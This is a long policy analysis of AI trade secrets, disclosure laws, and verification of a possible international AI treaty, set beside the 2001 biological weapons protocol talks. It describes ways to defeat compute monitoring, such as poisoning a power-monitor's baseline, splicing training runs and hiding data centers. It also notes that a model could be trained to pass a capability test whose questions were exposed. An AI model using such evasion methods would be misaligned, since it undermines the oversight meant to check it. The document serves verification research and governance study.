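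xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, explained the value of training data in a January 2026 court filing, *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Developers get much of their data from the same obvious places, so an advantage comes from whatever the others have missed. A company building a legal model might assemble a private collection of briefs on common legal questions, for example, and a competitor that learned of this could do the same. xAI also guards the size of its datasets and the way it cleans them, because the cleaning shows what the company thinks improves a model.

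Rivals can use the computing power spent on training a model to estimate what it cost, and how much its developer achieved by spending more rather than by finding better methods. PhRMA worried about disclosing fermenter capacity for a similar reason. Regulators want this figure because it is one of the few measurable signs that a model may be unusually capable. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware, computing power, data and training method, "given both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

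The public has the strongest claim to the results of safety tests, and companies publish many of them, but the details are more sensitive. A full account of a successful attack on a model's safeguards would help others repeat it. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well without being any safer. A bad result can also damage a company's reputation, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company withheld a result to protect the public or itself.

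### What governments guard

Armed forces and intelligence agencies do not want rivals to know which models they use, or what for. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, so the same models may now involve both military and commercial secrets. In 2001 negotiators could at least discuss drug plants and biodefense laboratories separately.

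Governments also classify some safety tests. Testers need to know the right answers to judge whether a model could help somebody build a nuclear weapon, and those answers are state secrets. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models in this way. Publishing a list of the questions a model answered correctly would do harm, though publishing only its score might not.

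The third kind of secret is what a government knows about weaknesses in AI systems. An agency that finds a way around a model's safeguards may keep it secret until the company has fixed the flaw, or because the agency wants to use it against an adversary. Donald Mahley's argument about biodefense declarations applies here too. If a country listed the attacks it has tested its AI systems against, an enemy could see which ones the country has not considered.

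### The Council of Europe's convention

The first binding international treaty on AI does not affect most of these secrets. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member countries, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. Article 3 lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security interests, although these activities must still comply with international law, and it excludes national defense altogether.

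Article 3 also lets each government choose whether to apply the convention's main obligations directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" instead. Press reports during the talks named the United States as the main advocate of leaving companies out, and human rights groups protested. Trade secrets probably don't explain the US position, because the convention has no inspectors and does not require companies to hand over technical data. The security exemption let the drafters avoid a dispute like the one in Geneva over biodefense declarations. The exemption probably made the convention easier to sign, but the convention therefore offers no precedent for checking military AI.

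### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, excludes AI systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. Member state governments wanted the national security part of this exclusion, and the European Parliament accepted it in the final negotiations in December 2023.

The Act treats companies' secrets differently. A company can use a trade secret to limit what it tells the public, but not to keep the regulator out. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training, which, according to the Act's preamble, should be broad rather than technically detailed, to protect trade secrets. The European Commission can demand documents, and from August 2026 it can evaluate a model itself and request access to the source code. Article 78 obliges officials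 to keep confidential business information secret.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, follows the same principle. Companies that sign its safety chapter publish summaries of their risk reports and may remove sensitive commercial information. The EU's AI Office gets the full reports, except where national security law requires redactions. This exception could matter for American companies, because the US government could classify a test result and keep it from European regulators.

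Google signed the code, although Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that requirements that "expose trade secrets" could slow the development of AI in Europe. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest, including the copyright rules. The code went ahead despite the secrecy complaint, and Google's decision suggests that it considered the risk to its trade secrets tolerable, or at least smaller than the risk of a bad relationship with the regulator.

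### Source code in trade agreements

Some trade agreements limit what governments can demand from foreign software companies. Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars members from requiring access to a foreign company's source code as a condition for selling its software. Software companies had sought such clauses to stop governments, above all China's, from demanding their technology in exchange for market access.

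The article lets regulators and courts demand source code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination" if they protect it from disclosure. An AI inspection of one company for a stated reason would probably qualify for this exception. A routine check of every model before its release is a harder case, because the government would be demanding access as a condition of sale. The distinction resembles the one in Geneva between a challenge investigation and a random visit.

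In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a similar source-code rule in World Trade Organization talks on electronic commerce, to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies. The text that negotiators published in July 2024 had no source-code clause, but existing agreements still have such clauses. Governments that wanted AI inspections would have to remember to write an exception into the new treaty.

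### California's redactions

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most advanced AI models that would have required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. He did not base the veto on trade secrets. The law that followed, SB 53, does not require audits, and a California Legislature analysis described it as "much narrower than its predecessor".

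Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenues above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a summary of their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. They must also describe how they use outside assessors and how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but they do not have to give any assessor access.

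Under California's AI law, a company may redact the documents it publishes to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. It must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. The redaction clause doesn't assign an official to review the redactions, though the state's attorney general could presumably ask for the full version during a lawsuit. The managed access rules in the 2001 draft were stricter, because they required whoever withheld something to answer the inspectors' question another way, while a company under the California law only has to give a reason.

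The law also protects companies' reports to the state. Companies send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's open-records law. From January 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without company names or trade secrets.

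The law counts the theft of model weights as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign government stole a company's weights, the company would have no duty under this definition to report it until somebody was hurt. The law also excludes lawful activities of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk.

Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, expect laws that protect trade secrets, as this one does, to survive legal challenges better than laws that don't. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, called the redactions a "safety valve" that may also defeat some of the law's purpose. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, made the same point about New York's RAISE Act, which also exempts trade secrets, and added that such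 exemptions create their own problems. The obvious one is that the company makes the initial decision about what counts as a secret.

### xAI's suit over training data

California's other AI disclosure law, AB 2013, has no exception for trade secrets, so it is the best available test of the industry's claim. The law, which Newsom signed in September 2024, requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the data, the number of items, any cleaning, and whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material. The law exempts models made for national security and supplied only to federal agencies.

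xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it posted a short summary that, by its own account, revealed no trade secrets. Its January motion argued that fuller compliance would give competitors a "roadmap", while consumers care about how a model performs and not about what went into it. The company's main constitutional claim was that forcing it to publish trade secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation. It also claimed that the law compels speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague.

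On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) gives a detailed account of the order. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not identified any. The company had admitted that many developers use overlapping data, and had not alleged that its own datasets were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals".

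xAI came closer on free speech, where Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that it would eventually win. He reasoned partly from a 2025 appeals decision in a case that PhRMA had brought against Oregon over a drug-price disclosure law. The drug industry's resistance to disclosure has thus helped to shape the law on AI secrets, though in this instance the precedent mostly helped the state.

The judge's demand for details need not expose a company's secrets, because courts can restrict who sees them. xAI's motion cites a protective order of September 2024 in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright suit by authors. OpenAI agreed to let the authors' lawyers and experts examine its training data in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection. This is close to managed access. OpenAI accepted the arrangement even though the visitors represented its opponents in a lawsuit, but they were American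 lawyers whom a judge could punish for a leak.

OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries and did not sue, which also counts against xAI. According to the Popular AI newsletter article *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. A competitor would learn almost nothing from it. Hattingh argued that trade secrets usually lie in specifics, so a company could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule it uses.

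That argument weakens as the summaries get more detailed, and nobody knows how much detail California can demand. Regulators have issued no guidance, according to Sokhansanj. In its appeal, xAI argued that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals what to collect. Mahley reasoned the same way about biodefense declarations, though he was concerned with enemies rather than competitors. The reasoning has some merit, because if a company's list included an archive that nobody else had thought of, a single line would reveal it. But xAI has not shown that its list includes anything like that.

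Hattingh conceded to xAI that the public's interest in training data is less obvious than its interest in food ingredients, for example, and that a confidential report to a regulator might satisfy some of it. Sokhansanj added that AB 2013 covers models released since 2022, before the law existed. This could strengthen the property claim, because companies developed those models without knowing that they would have to describe the data. The Knight Institute, a free-speech center at Columbia University, supported California in its brief to the appeals court, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that a few large companies control what the public can learn about AI systems.

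The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard the case on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, and the law remained in force. xAI has also sued Colorado over its AI law (Simpson, 2026, *xAI v. Bonta*).

These suits matter for a treaty because the United States would have to carry out inspections under its own law, and companies could raise the same objections to them. For this reason, the Clinton White House promised in 1998 to protect constitutional rights in any protocol. A treaty that required companies to give information to inspectors bound to keep it confidential would be easier to defend than AB 2013, which requires companies to publish it.

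### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting of leaders and AI executives that produced a declaration on the most advanced models, published as Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration lists verification among the areas that need "tangible and immediate results". Macron announced afterwards that the participants had committed to better "independent and public" evaluation of the risks.

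In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories promise "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" in general terms. But the developers promise to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already admits outside testers can carry on as before, and one that does not could argue that it need not start. The signatories will publish only the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations, and the declaration does not define "sensitive" or name anyone to decide what is.

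The published text doesn't show who asked for these qualifications, or whether their reason was trade secrets, security or a general dislike of obligations. Some are sensible, since publishing every successful attack on a model would be reckless.

The declaration goes further on whistleblowers, with governments promising secure channels for employees to report serious risks without retaliation. Defectors revealed far more about the Soviet biological weapons program than any visit did, so this promise could be more useful than the one on testing.

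The published lists of signatories differ. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies, while the Dutch government's list has nine of each and includes Britain and Japan. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral are on both. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. The declaration therefore does not bind, even politically, the two governments whose companies build most of the leading models. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacks teeth.

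An earlier agreement had wider support. At the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and others agreed that government agencies would test their next models before and after release. Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* reports that agencies from the EU and ten countries, including the United States, would take part. The agreement was also voluntary, and China did not join. But it gave the testing to governments, whereas the Paris developers promised to work with "qualified independent evaluators" without saying who those would be.

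### Copying, espionage and the choice of inspectors

American companies fear losing secrets mostly to Chinese competitors, and this fear is based on actual cases. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centers while secretly working with two companies in China. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used its models for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Distillation doesn't require a break-in, because the copier only has to send a model a very large number of questions and collect the replies.

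Inspectors test a model by sending it questions and collecting replies, which can also be used to build a copy of it. An inspector with unlimited access could gather material for a copy while appearing to do a thorough job. The risk is small for a model that anyone can already pay to use. It is greater for unreleased models, which inspectors would have the most reason to test.

Fear of espionage would also make it hard to choose inspectors. Macron told G7 leaders in 2026 that democratic countries ultimately want to keep advanced AI from authoritarian regimes, SecurityWeek reported. A government with that aim would probably not want a Chinese engineer inspecting an American laboratory, and Beijing would presumably object to an American inspecting a Chinese one. Using only international civil servants, as the biological protocol would have done, might not remove the suspicion. The treaty would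 be worth little without China as a member, and members usually expect to supply some of the staff.

Inspectors from neutral countries would help, but few people understand the most advanced models, and many of them have worked for the companies they would be inspecting. Keeping foreigners out also doesn't guarantee that secrets stay safe. In August 2025, xAI sued one of its own former engineers over trade secrets. Companies already accept the risk that an employee will leave for a rival, and an inspector on a short, supervised visit would usually see much less than an employee does. The difference is that a company chooses its employees and can sue them.

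### What companies have said about inspection

No leading AI company has endorsed international inspection more clearly than OpenAI did in May 2023. Its post *Governance of superintelligence*, by chief executive Sam Altman and two colleagues, proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new body would have authority over the most powerful AI projects and could "inspect systems, require audits", and limit how companies deploy their models.

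Altman's proposal to the G7 leaders in 2026 was milder. SecurityWeek quotes him asking for an international forum that sets "globally accepted standards for testing" and gives impartial analysis of capabilities and risks. Such a forum could do useful work without entering anybody's premises. Altman did not repeat the idea of inspections in the quoted passage, but one speech does not prove that OpenAI has dropped it.

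Lobbying is better evidence of what companies will accept, because it concerns rules that might apply to them. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California bill that required audits, arguing that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models. Anthropic was more favorable to an amended version, and in September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, which let companies redact their secrets. Google objected to the EU's code but signed it. Of these companies, only xAI has gone to court to stop a disclosure law.

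PhRMA supported a treaty but opposed routine visits. AI companies have not yet had to say which inspections they would accept, since no government has proposed a draft treaty that includes any. But they have some experience of giving outsiders access, whereas the drug companies had hosted no official trial visit by 2001. Several AI companies already let outside evaluators test their models before release, and OpenAI let its opponents in a lawsuit examine its training data.

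## Checking an AI treaty without exposing secrets, compared with 2001

Under the 2001 draft, an inspector would have had to walk through a vaccine plant to find out what it was doing, and would have remembered what was there. Researchers who study AI treaties want to replace most of such a visit with measurements and sealed computers, so that an inspector learns little beyond whether a company kept a rule. The idea is promising for data centers that a government declares, but it does much less about hidden ones. Undeclared sites were also the weak point of the biological protocol.

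### What a treaty might limit

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, lists rules that governments might want to check. These rules could require developers to test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities at regular intervals, add safeguards before releasing a model widely, or stop work on a model whose risks nobody can manage. Other rules could limit military models or require developers to publish how much computing they used.

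Other proposals would cap the computing used to train a model. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found four that set a numerical cap. Two would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations, one above 10²⁵ and one above 10²⁴. California's AI law applies from 10²⁶ operations, which is 100 times the lowest of these caps and a tenth of the highest.

The number of operations used to train a model is much easier to check than the purpose of a fermenter, but it is only a proxy for danger. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for such checks, pointed out that training a useful model takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in code and data, which gives AI its own dual-use problem. A treaty that capped computing would avoid most of the BWC's ambiguity, but one that banned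 dangerous abilities would bring some of it back, because somebody would have to decide which test results count as dangerous.

Baker and colleagues argue that, under either kind of treaty, inspectors have to establish that the declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the known data centers did nothing else, and that nobody is hiding another data center. The first two checks require the model weights, the training data and the code. The AI proposals would therefore require far more information than the biological declarations did, but they are meant to ensure that no person sees it.

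### Counting chips and data centers

Chip makers would report every AI chip they produce, and a registry would record its owner and location. Inspectors would check random samples of chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction. This is feasible because so few companies make the parts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Nobody could have traced fermenters this way, because breweries use them too.

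A registry would expose who owns chips, how many they own, and where the chips are. A rival could use this to estimate how large a model a company can train. Baker and colleagues consider ownership much less sensitive than use, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

Governments have long done this kind of accounting, but they lack an initial inventory of AI chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It has matched just 15 percent of the total to particular data centers, though it looked only for large ones.

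### Measuring power and network traffic

Knowing where a chip is does not reveal what it is doing, but its electricity use gives a clue, because training a model and answering users' questions draw current in different patterns. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a clamped probe to record the supply current of a single Nvidia chip for 23.4 hours. The method starts with a recording of the permitted work, here idling and answering prompts. Software learns the current pattern of that work and flags everything else.

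The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. Over a test day, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The weak point is the first recording, when the inspector has to rely on the operator and the operator gains most from cheating. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording "permitted" work, the monitoring software learns to accept training. Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to 340 stretches of honest work, and the software then missed one kind of disguised training completely, with no sign that anything was wrong.

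The test also used only one chip and a small model. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is excellent for a single chip, but at that rate a data center with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine the readings somehow, or honest companies would be under constant suspicion, as Alan Zelicoff thought they would be with biological visits. Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

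A power sensor exposes little. It shows how busy the chips are and when, which could let a rival estimate the size of a training run, but it does not capture the model itself. A bigger worry is that someone might build a spying or sabotage device into the sensor. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, public design, keep the sensors off the internet and take apart a random sample.

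An inspector would learn much more from a network tap, which reads the data passing between computers, but it would also put much more at risk, since that traffic can include the weights. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would sit at the edge of a data center and keep only fingerprints of what goes in and out. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file is altered and can't be used to rebuild it. The device is still a sketch. Taps inside the data center would be harder, because by Baker and colleagues' estimate the traffic at one tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. Nobody yet knows how to confirm from such traffic that the machines ran only the declared work.

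### Re-running samples in a sealed facility

The most ambitious method repeats small pieces of a declared training run. Published designs differ in detail, but the main steps are these:

1. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the data used in between. It gives the inspector a fingerprint of each piece.
2. When the run is over, and the developer can no longer change the files without spoiling the fingerprints, the inspector picks some pieces at random.
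3. The developer brings the files for those pieces to a data center that both sides guard. The inspector's side supplies and protects the computers. The developer's side controls the doors and every cable that leads out.
4. The computers check the files against the fingerprints, repeat the training steps and compare the result with the weights that the developer saved.
5. Only a short answer leaves the building, such as "match" or "no match".

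Shavit also proposes that the chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights in their memory. An inspector who examined a chip could then ask the developer which declared run the fingerprint came from.

Under managed access at the vaccine plant, a range that hid the company's yield could also hide a small diversion. A sealed computer can check the exact figures and report only whether they add up, so protecting the secret no longer weakens the evidence. The computer can also protect the inspectors' secrets. Harack (2026) notes in *AI Verification* that a test of whether a model understands biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and that a developer who saw the questions could train the model to pass.

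If the seal failed, far more could be lost than a visitor to a drug plant could memorize, because one copied file can contain the whole model. How well the security works therefore matters more than the principle behind it. Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran jointly inspected code on private data from more than one organization. It relied on confidential computing, a chip feature that lets an agreed program use data without revealing them to the other party. Harack thinks this is good enough for commercial models but would not trust it to keep state secrets from American or Chinese hackers. That caution seems right, since Baker and colleagues report that researchers found 55 weaknesses in Intel's and AMD's versions of this and related technology in 2024. A jointly guarded building would be safer, but it is still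 only a proposal.

Re-running sampled pieces of training works at a very small scale. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested it on models with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. Leading models are many thousands of times larger. Repeating the sampled pieces took less than 1.5 seconds per run, but the full procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mostly because the checkers first trained a model of their own for comparison. No inspectorate could afford that for a leading model. The procedure also rejected up to 4.4 percent of honest runs.

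A developer could cheat this check in several ways. It could join pieces of two different runs, and a random sample would probably miss the join. It could also write "training" code that copies finished weights out of the data instead of computing them. Choosing the starting weights and the order of the data at random would block some of these tricks. But a fixed random order is impossible when the model generates its own training data as it goes, as in some reinforcement learning methods that leading developers now rely on.

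### Interviews

Interviews need no new technology. Building a leading model takes many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A secret project on that scale would need many of its staff to lie convincingly or stay silent. In Iraq, interviews had helped to expose false official cover stories.

The people who could reveal a violation also know the training methods, so interviewing them could expose trade secrets that no fingerprint would protect. Inspectors could reduce the risk by asking only questions from a short agreed list, such as whether the employee has worked on any training run that the company did not declare. Interviews would work less well if a cheater needed only a few loyal people, and the number needed will probably fall as AI takes over more of the engineering. Scher and Thiergart (2025),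 in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, still regard low-tech methods as critical if governments need a system soon.

### Catching a false declaration

Re-running a small sample of the pieces of a training run can be enough to detect a false declaration. Suppose a developer declares a run in 10,000 pieces and 500 of them are false, perhaps because the chips were doing something forbidden at the time and the developer made up the results.

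If the inspector re-runs one piece chosen at random, there is a 95 percent chance that it is genuine and the developer gets away with it. The chance that 60 random pieces are all genuine is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, which is about 4.6 percent. So the inspector has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false piece after repeating only 0.6 percent of the work. In general, if a fraction *f* of the declared work is false and the inspector re-runs *k* random pieces, the chance of catching it is

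1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

The chance of catching a cheat hardly depends on the length of the run, so checking a huge model takes about as many samples as checking a modest one. But it depends heavily on the share of pieces that are false. If only 1 percent are false, 60 samples give about a 45 percent chance of catching the cheat, and the inspector needs about 300 to raise that to 95 percent.

Nguyen and colleagues derive the same formula and add that the developer must not know which pieces will be checked until after handing over the fingerprints. Otherwise it could do those pieces honestly and fake the rest. The re-run must also be reliable. If small differences between chips made honest pieces fail to match 1 percent of the time, then by the same formula 45 percent of honest developers would fail at least one of 60 checks. A mismatch would therefore have to be checked again before anyone accused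 the developer.

### The site nobody declared

Now suppose that every declared piece is genuine, but the developer trains the forbidden model in an undeclared building. The false fraction *f* is zero, so the chance of detection is zero, whether the inspector re-runs 60 pieces or all 10,000. Edward Lacey and Donald Mahley both made this objection to the biological protocol in July 2001. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024), a survey of arms control agreements and their lessons for AI, quotes Mahley's warning that a violator could "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities".

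For AI, the gap depends on how large a data center a government can hide. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can detect data centers down to about 10 megawatts, enough to run some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. One program that searches satellite images found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Larger sites need cooling equipment that would stand out on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container. If a government actively hid a site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice.

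A hidden site with 10,000 H100 chips could exceed the strictest proposed limit, 10²⁴ operations, in about three and a half days. This assumes that each chip achieves a third of its peak speed, which is roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. The same site would need five weeks to reach 10²⁵ and more than nine years to reach 10²⁷, though a site ten times larger could reach 10²⁷ in about a year. A stricter limit would therefore be easier to break in secret, but a looser one would allow more dangerous models.

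At present this is a much better position than biology's, because a 50-liter fermenter could be enough for a biological arsenal and no satellite could find it. Lacey's objection is therefore weaker for AI than it was for germs, but it gets stronger every year. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to keep reducing the amount of computing that a dangerous model needs, so governments would have to lower the limit over time.

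Baker and colleagues discuss making hidden chips useless by designing chips to stop working properly unless someone regularly renews their license. Chips already in use may lack features secure enough for this, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Whoever issued the licenses could also switch off another country's AI, which no great power would accept from a rival. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

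Inspectors would still have to visit a suspicious building once it was traced. A sealed facility would not protect secrets there, because inspectors looking for computers would see whatever else was in the building. If the building were a military base, negotiators would face the same disputes over managed access as in the 1990s.

### The two cases side by side

The table sets the biological talks in 2001 beside the situation for AI at the end of 2026.

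| | Biology, 2001 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | About 2,500 expected in declarations; thousands more could make weapons | 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, by a 2023 estimate that includes ordinary ones; 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatt |
| Visibility | A weapons plant fits in an ordinary building | Large data centers are visible from space; small ones are not |
| Most valuable secret | An engineered microbe, in one case valued at over $1 billion, that copies itself | Model weights, which anyone with access can copy like any other file |
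| Companies | Many drug, vaccine and biotechnology firms | A few leading developers, and one dominant chip maker |
| Industry's attitude | For declarations and investigations, against routine visits | Mixed: some outside testing, one lawsuit, no position on a draft treaty |
| State secrets | Biodefense, including undeclared projects | Military and intelligence uses, often of commercial models |
| Who can block a deal | Any member, under the consensus rule | Above all the United States and China |

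An AI treaty's clearest advantage is that there are few large data centers and chip makers to monitor. Biological inspectors could have visited only a small fraction of the relevant sites, while an AI inspectorate could in principle watch every large data center all the time. But having few companies also gives each one more influence. In 2001 no single drug company mattered much to the American position. Today each leading AI developer is important enough to its government that its objections would be hard to overrule, and a treaty that slowed one of them would in effect slow the country.

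State secrecy looks like a bigger obstacle to verification than it was in 2001. Biodefense was a small part of the American military effort, and officials could list its laboratories. AI is spreading throughout defense and intelligence work, and the same data center may serve a hospital and an air force. Scher and Thiergart advise governments to build AI data centers away from sensitive military installations, so that close monitoring exposes fewer secrets. The Pentagon's worries about exposing unrelated work near its biodefense laboratories show why this is sensible. Governments could follow the advice before any negotiation begins.

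An AI treaty could need fewer parties than the protocol did. A deal between the United States and China would not need the consent of Iran, Russia or fifty other governments, and would not have to include something for everyone, as the 1994 mandate did. But either government could veto the whole deal, and Wasil and colleagues point out that two-party agreements can break down over unrelated events. Russia stopped American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine.

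### Would secrecy stop a deal again?

Harack, an Oxford researcher and the most direct optimist, wrote in April 2026 that if the United States and China agreed to an AI oversight treaty, they could check each other "without having to spill their secrets". The argument is that an inspector will remember a factory's layout, but both sides can read a program line by line beforehand to make sure that it keeps only the result. Software could take over most of the routine visits, the part of the biological protocol that PhRMA fought hardest.

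The fuller study behind that article, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), is more cautious. Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules on computing in data centers, but could after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expected only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons, because of technical problems as well as military secrecy. They call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements. On their estimate, an AI treaty would face something like the biodefense problem if it covered weapons, but might not if it left them out.

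Other researchers doubt that governments would accept the burden of verification. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, thought states would probably accept less of a burden for AI than for nuclear weapons because they took the danger less seriously, though that could change. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that if governments did not trust the monitoring devices, they might demand to see everything the chips were doing, or switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Full access would expose every secret, while a shutdown would give up the income from AI.

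Wasil and colleagues write that the United States rejected the BWC protocol over proprietary information, and conclude that an AI agreement will have to balance openness with privacy. Elsewhere in the same survey, they attribute the rejection to the weakness of the protocol's checks. The second explanation is closer to the record. The 2001 draft met many of the drug industry's demands, but the United States still rejected it because it saw no benefit that could justify the remaining risk.

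This matters for AI because most of the new research is about protecting secrets on declared sites. A perfect sealed facility would answer PhRMA's old complaint but not Lacey's. An American or Chinese official who believed the other side could hide a data center would see little point in taking even a tiny risk with the weights. The better governments get at finding hidden chips, the more risk to their own secrets they can justify, so money spent on chip registries and whistleblower protection might do as much for a treaty as money spent on cryptography.

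Governments would also have to trust the tests. Biological inspections never had an official trial at an American drug company, which might have persuaded doubters. Baker and colleagues want pilot programs with AI companies first, followed by contests in which skilled attackers, possibly including intelligence agencies, try to defeat the methods. An AI company could host such a trial with an old model whose secrets have lost most of their value, which a drug company with a single profitable microbe could not do. Research on monitoring hardware has received little money so far. The main grants that Baker and colleagues found totaled between $6 million and $14 million over 2024 and 2025, and the larger figure would buy about 470 H100 chips.
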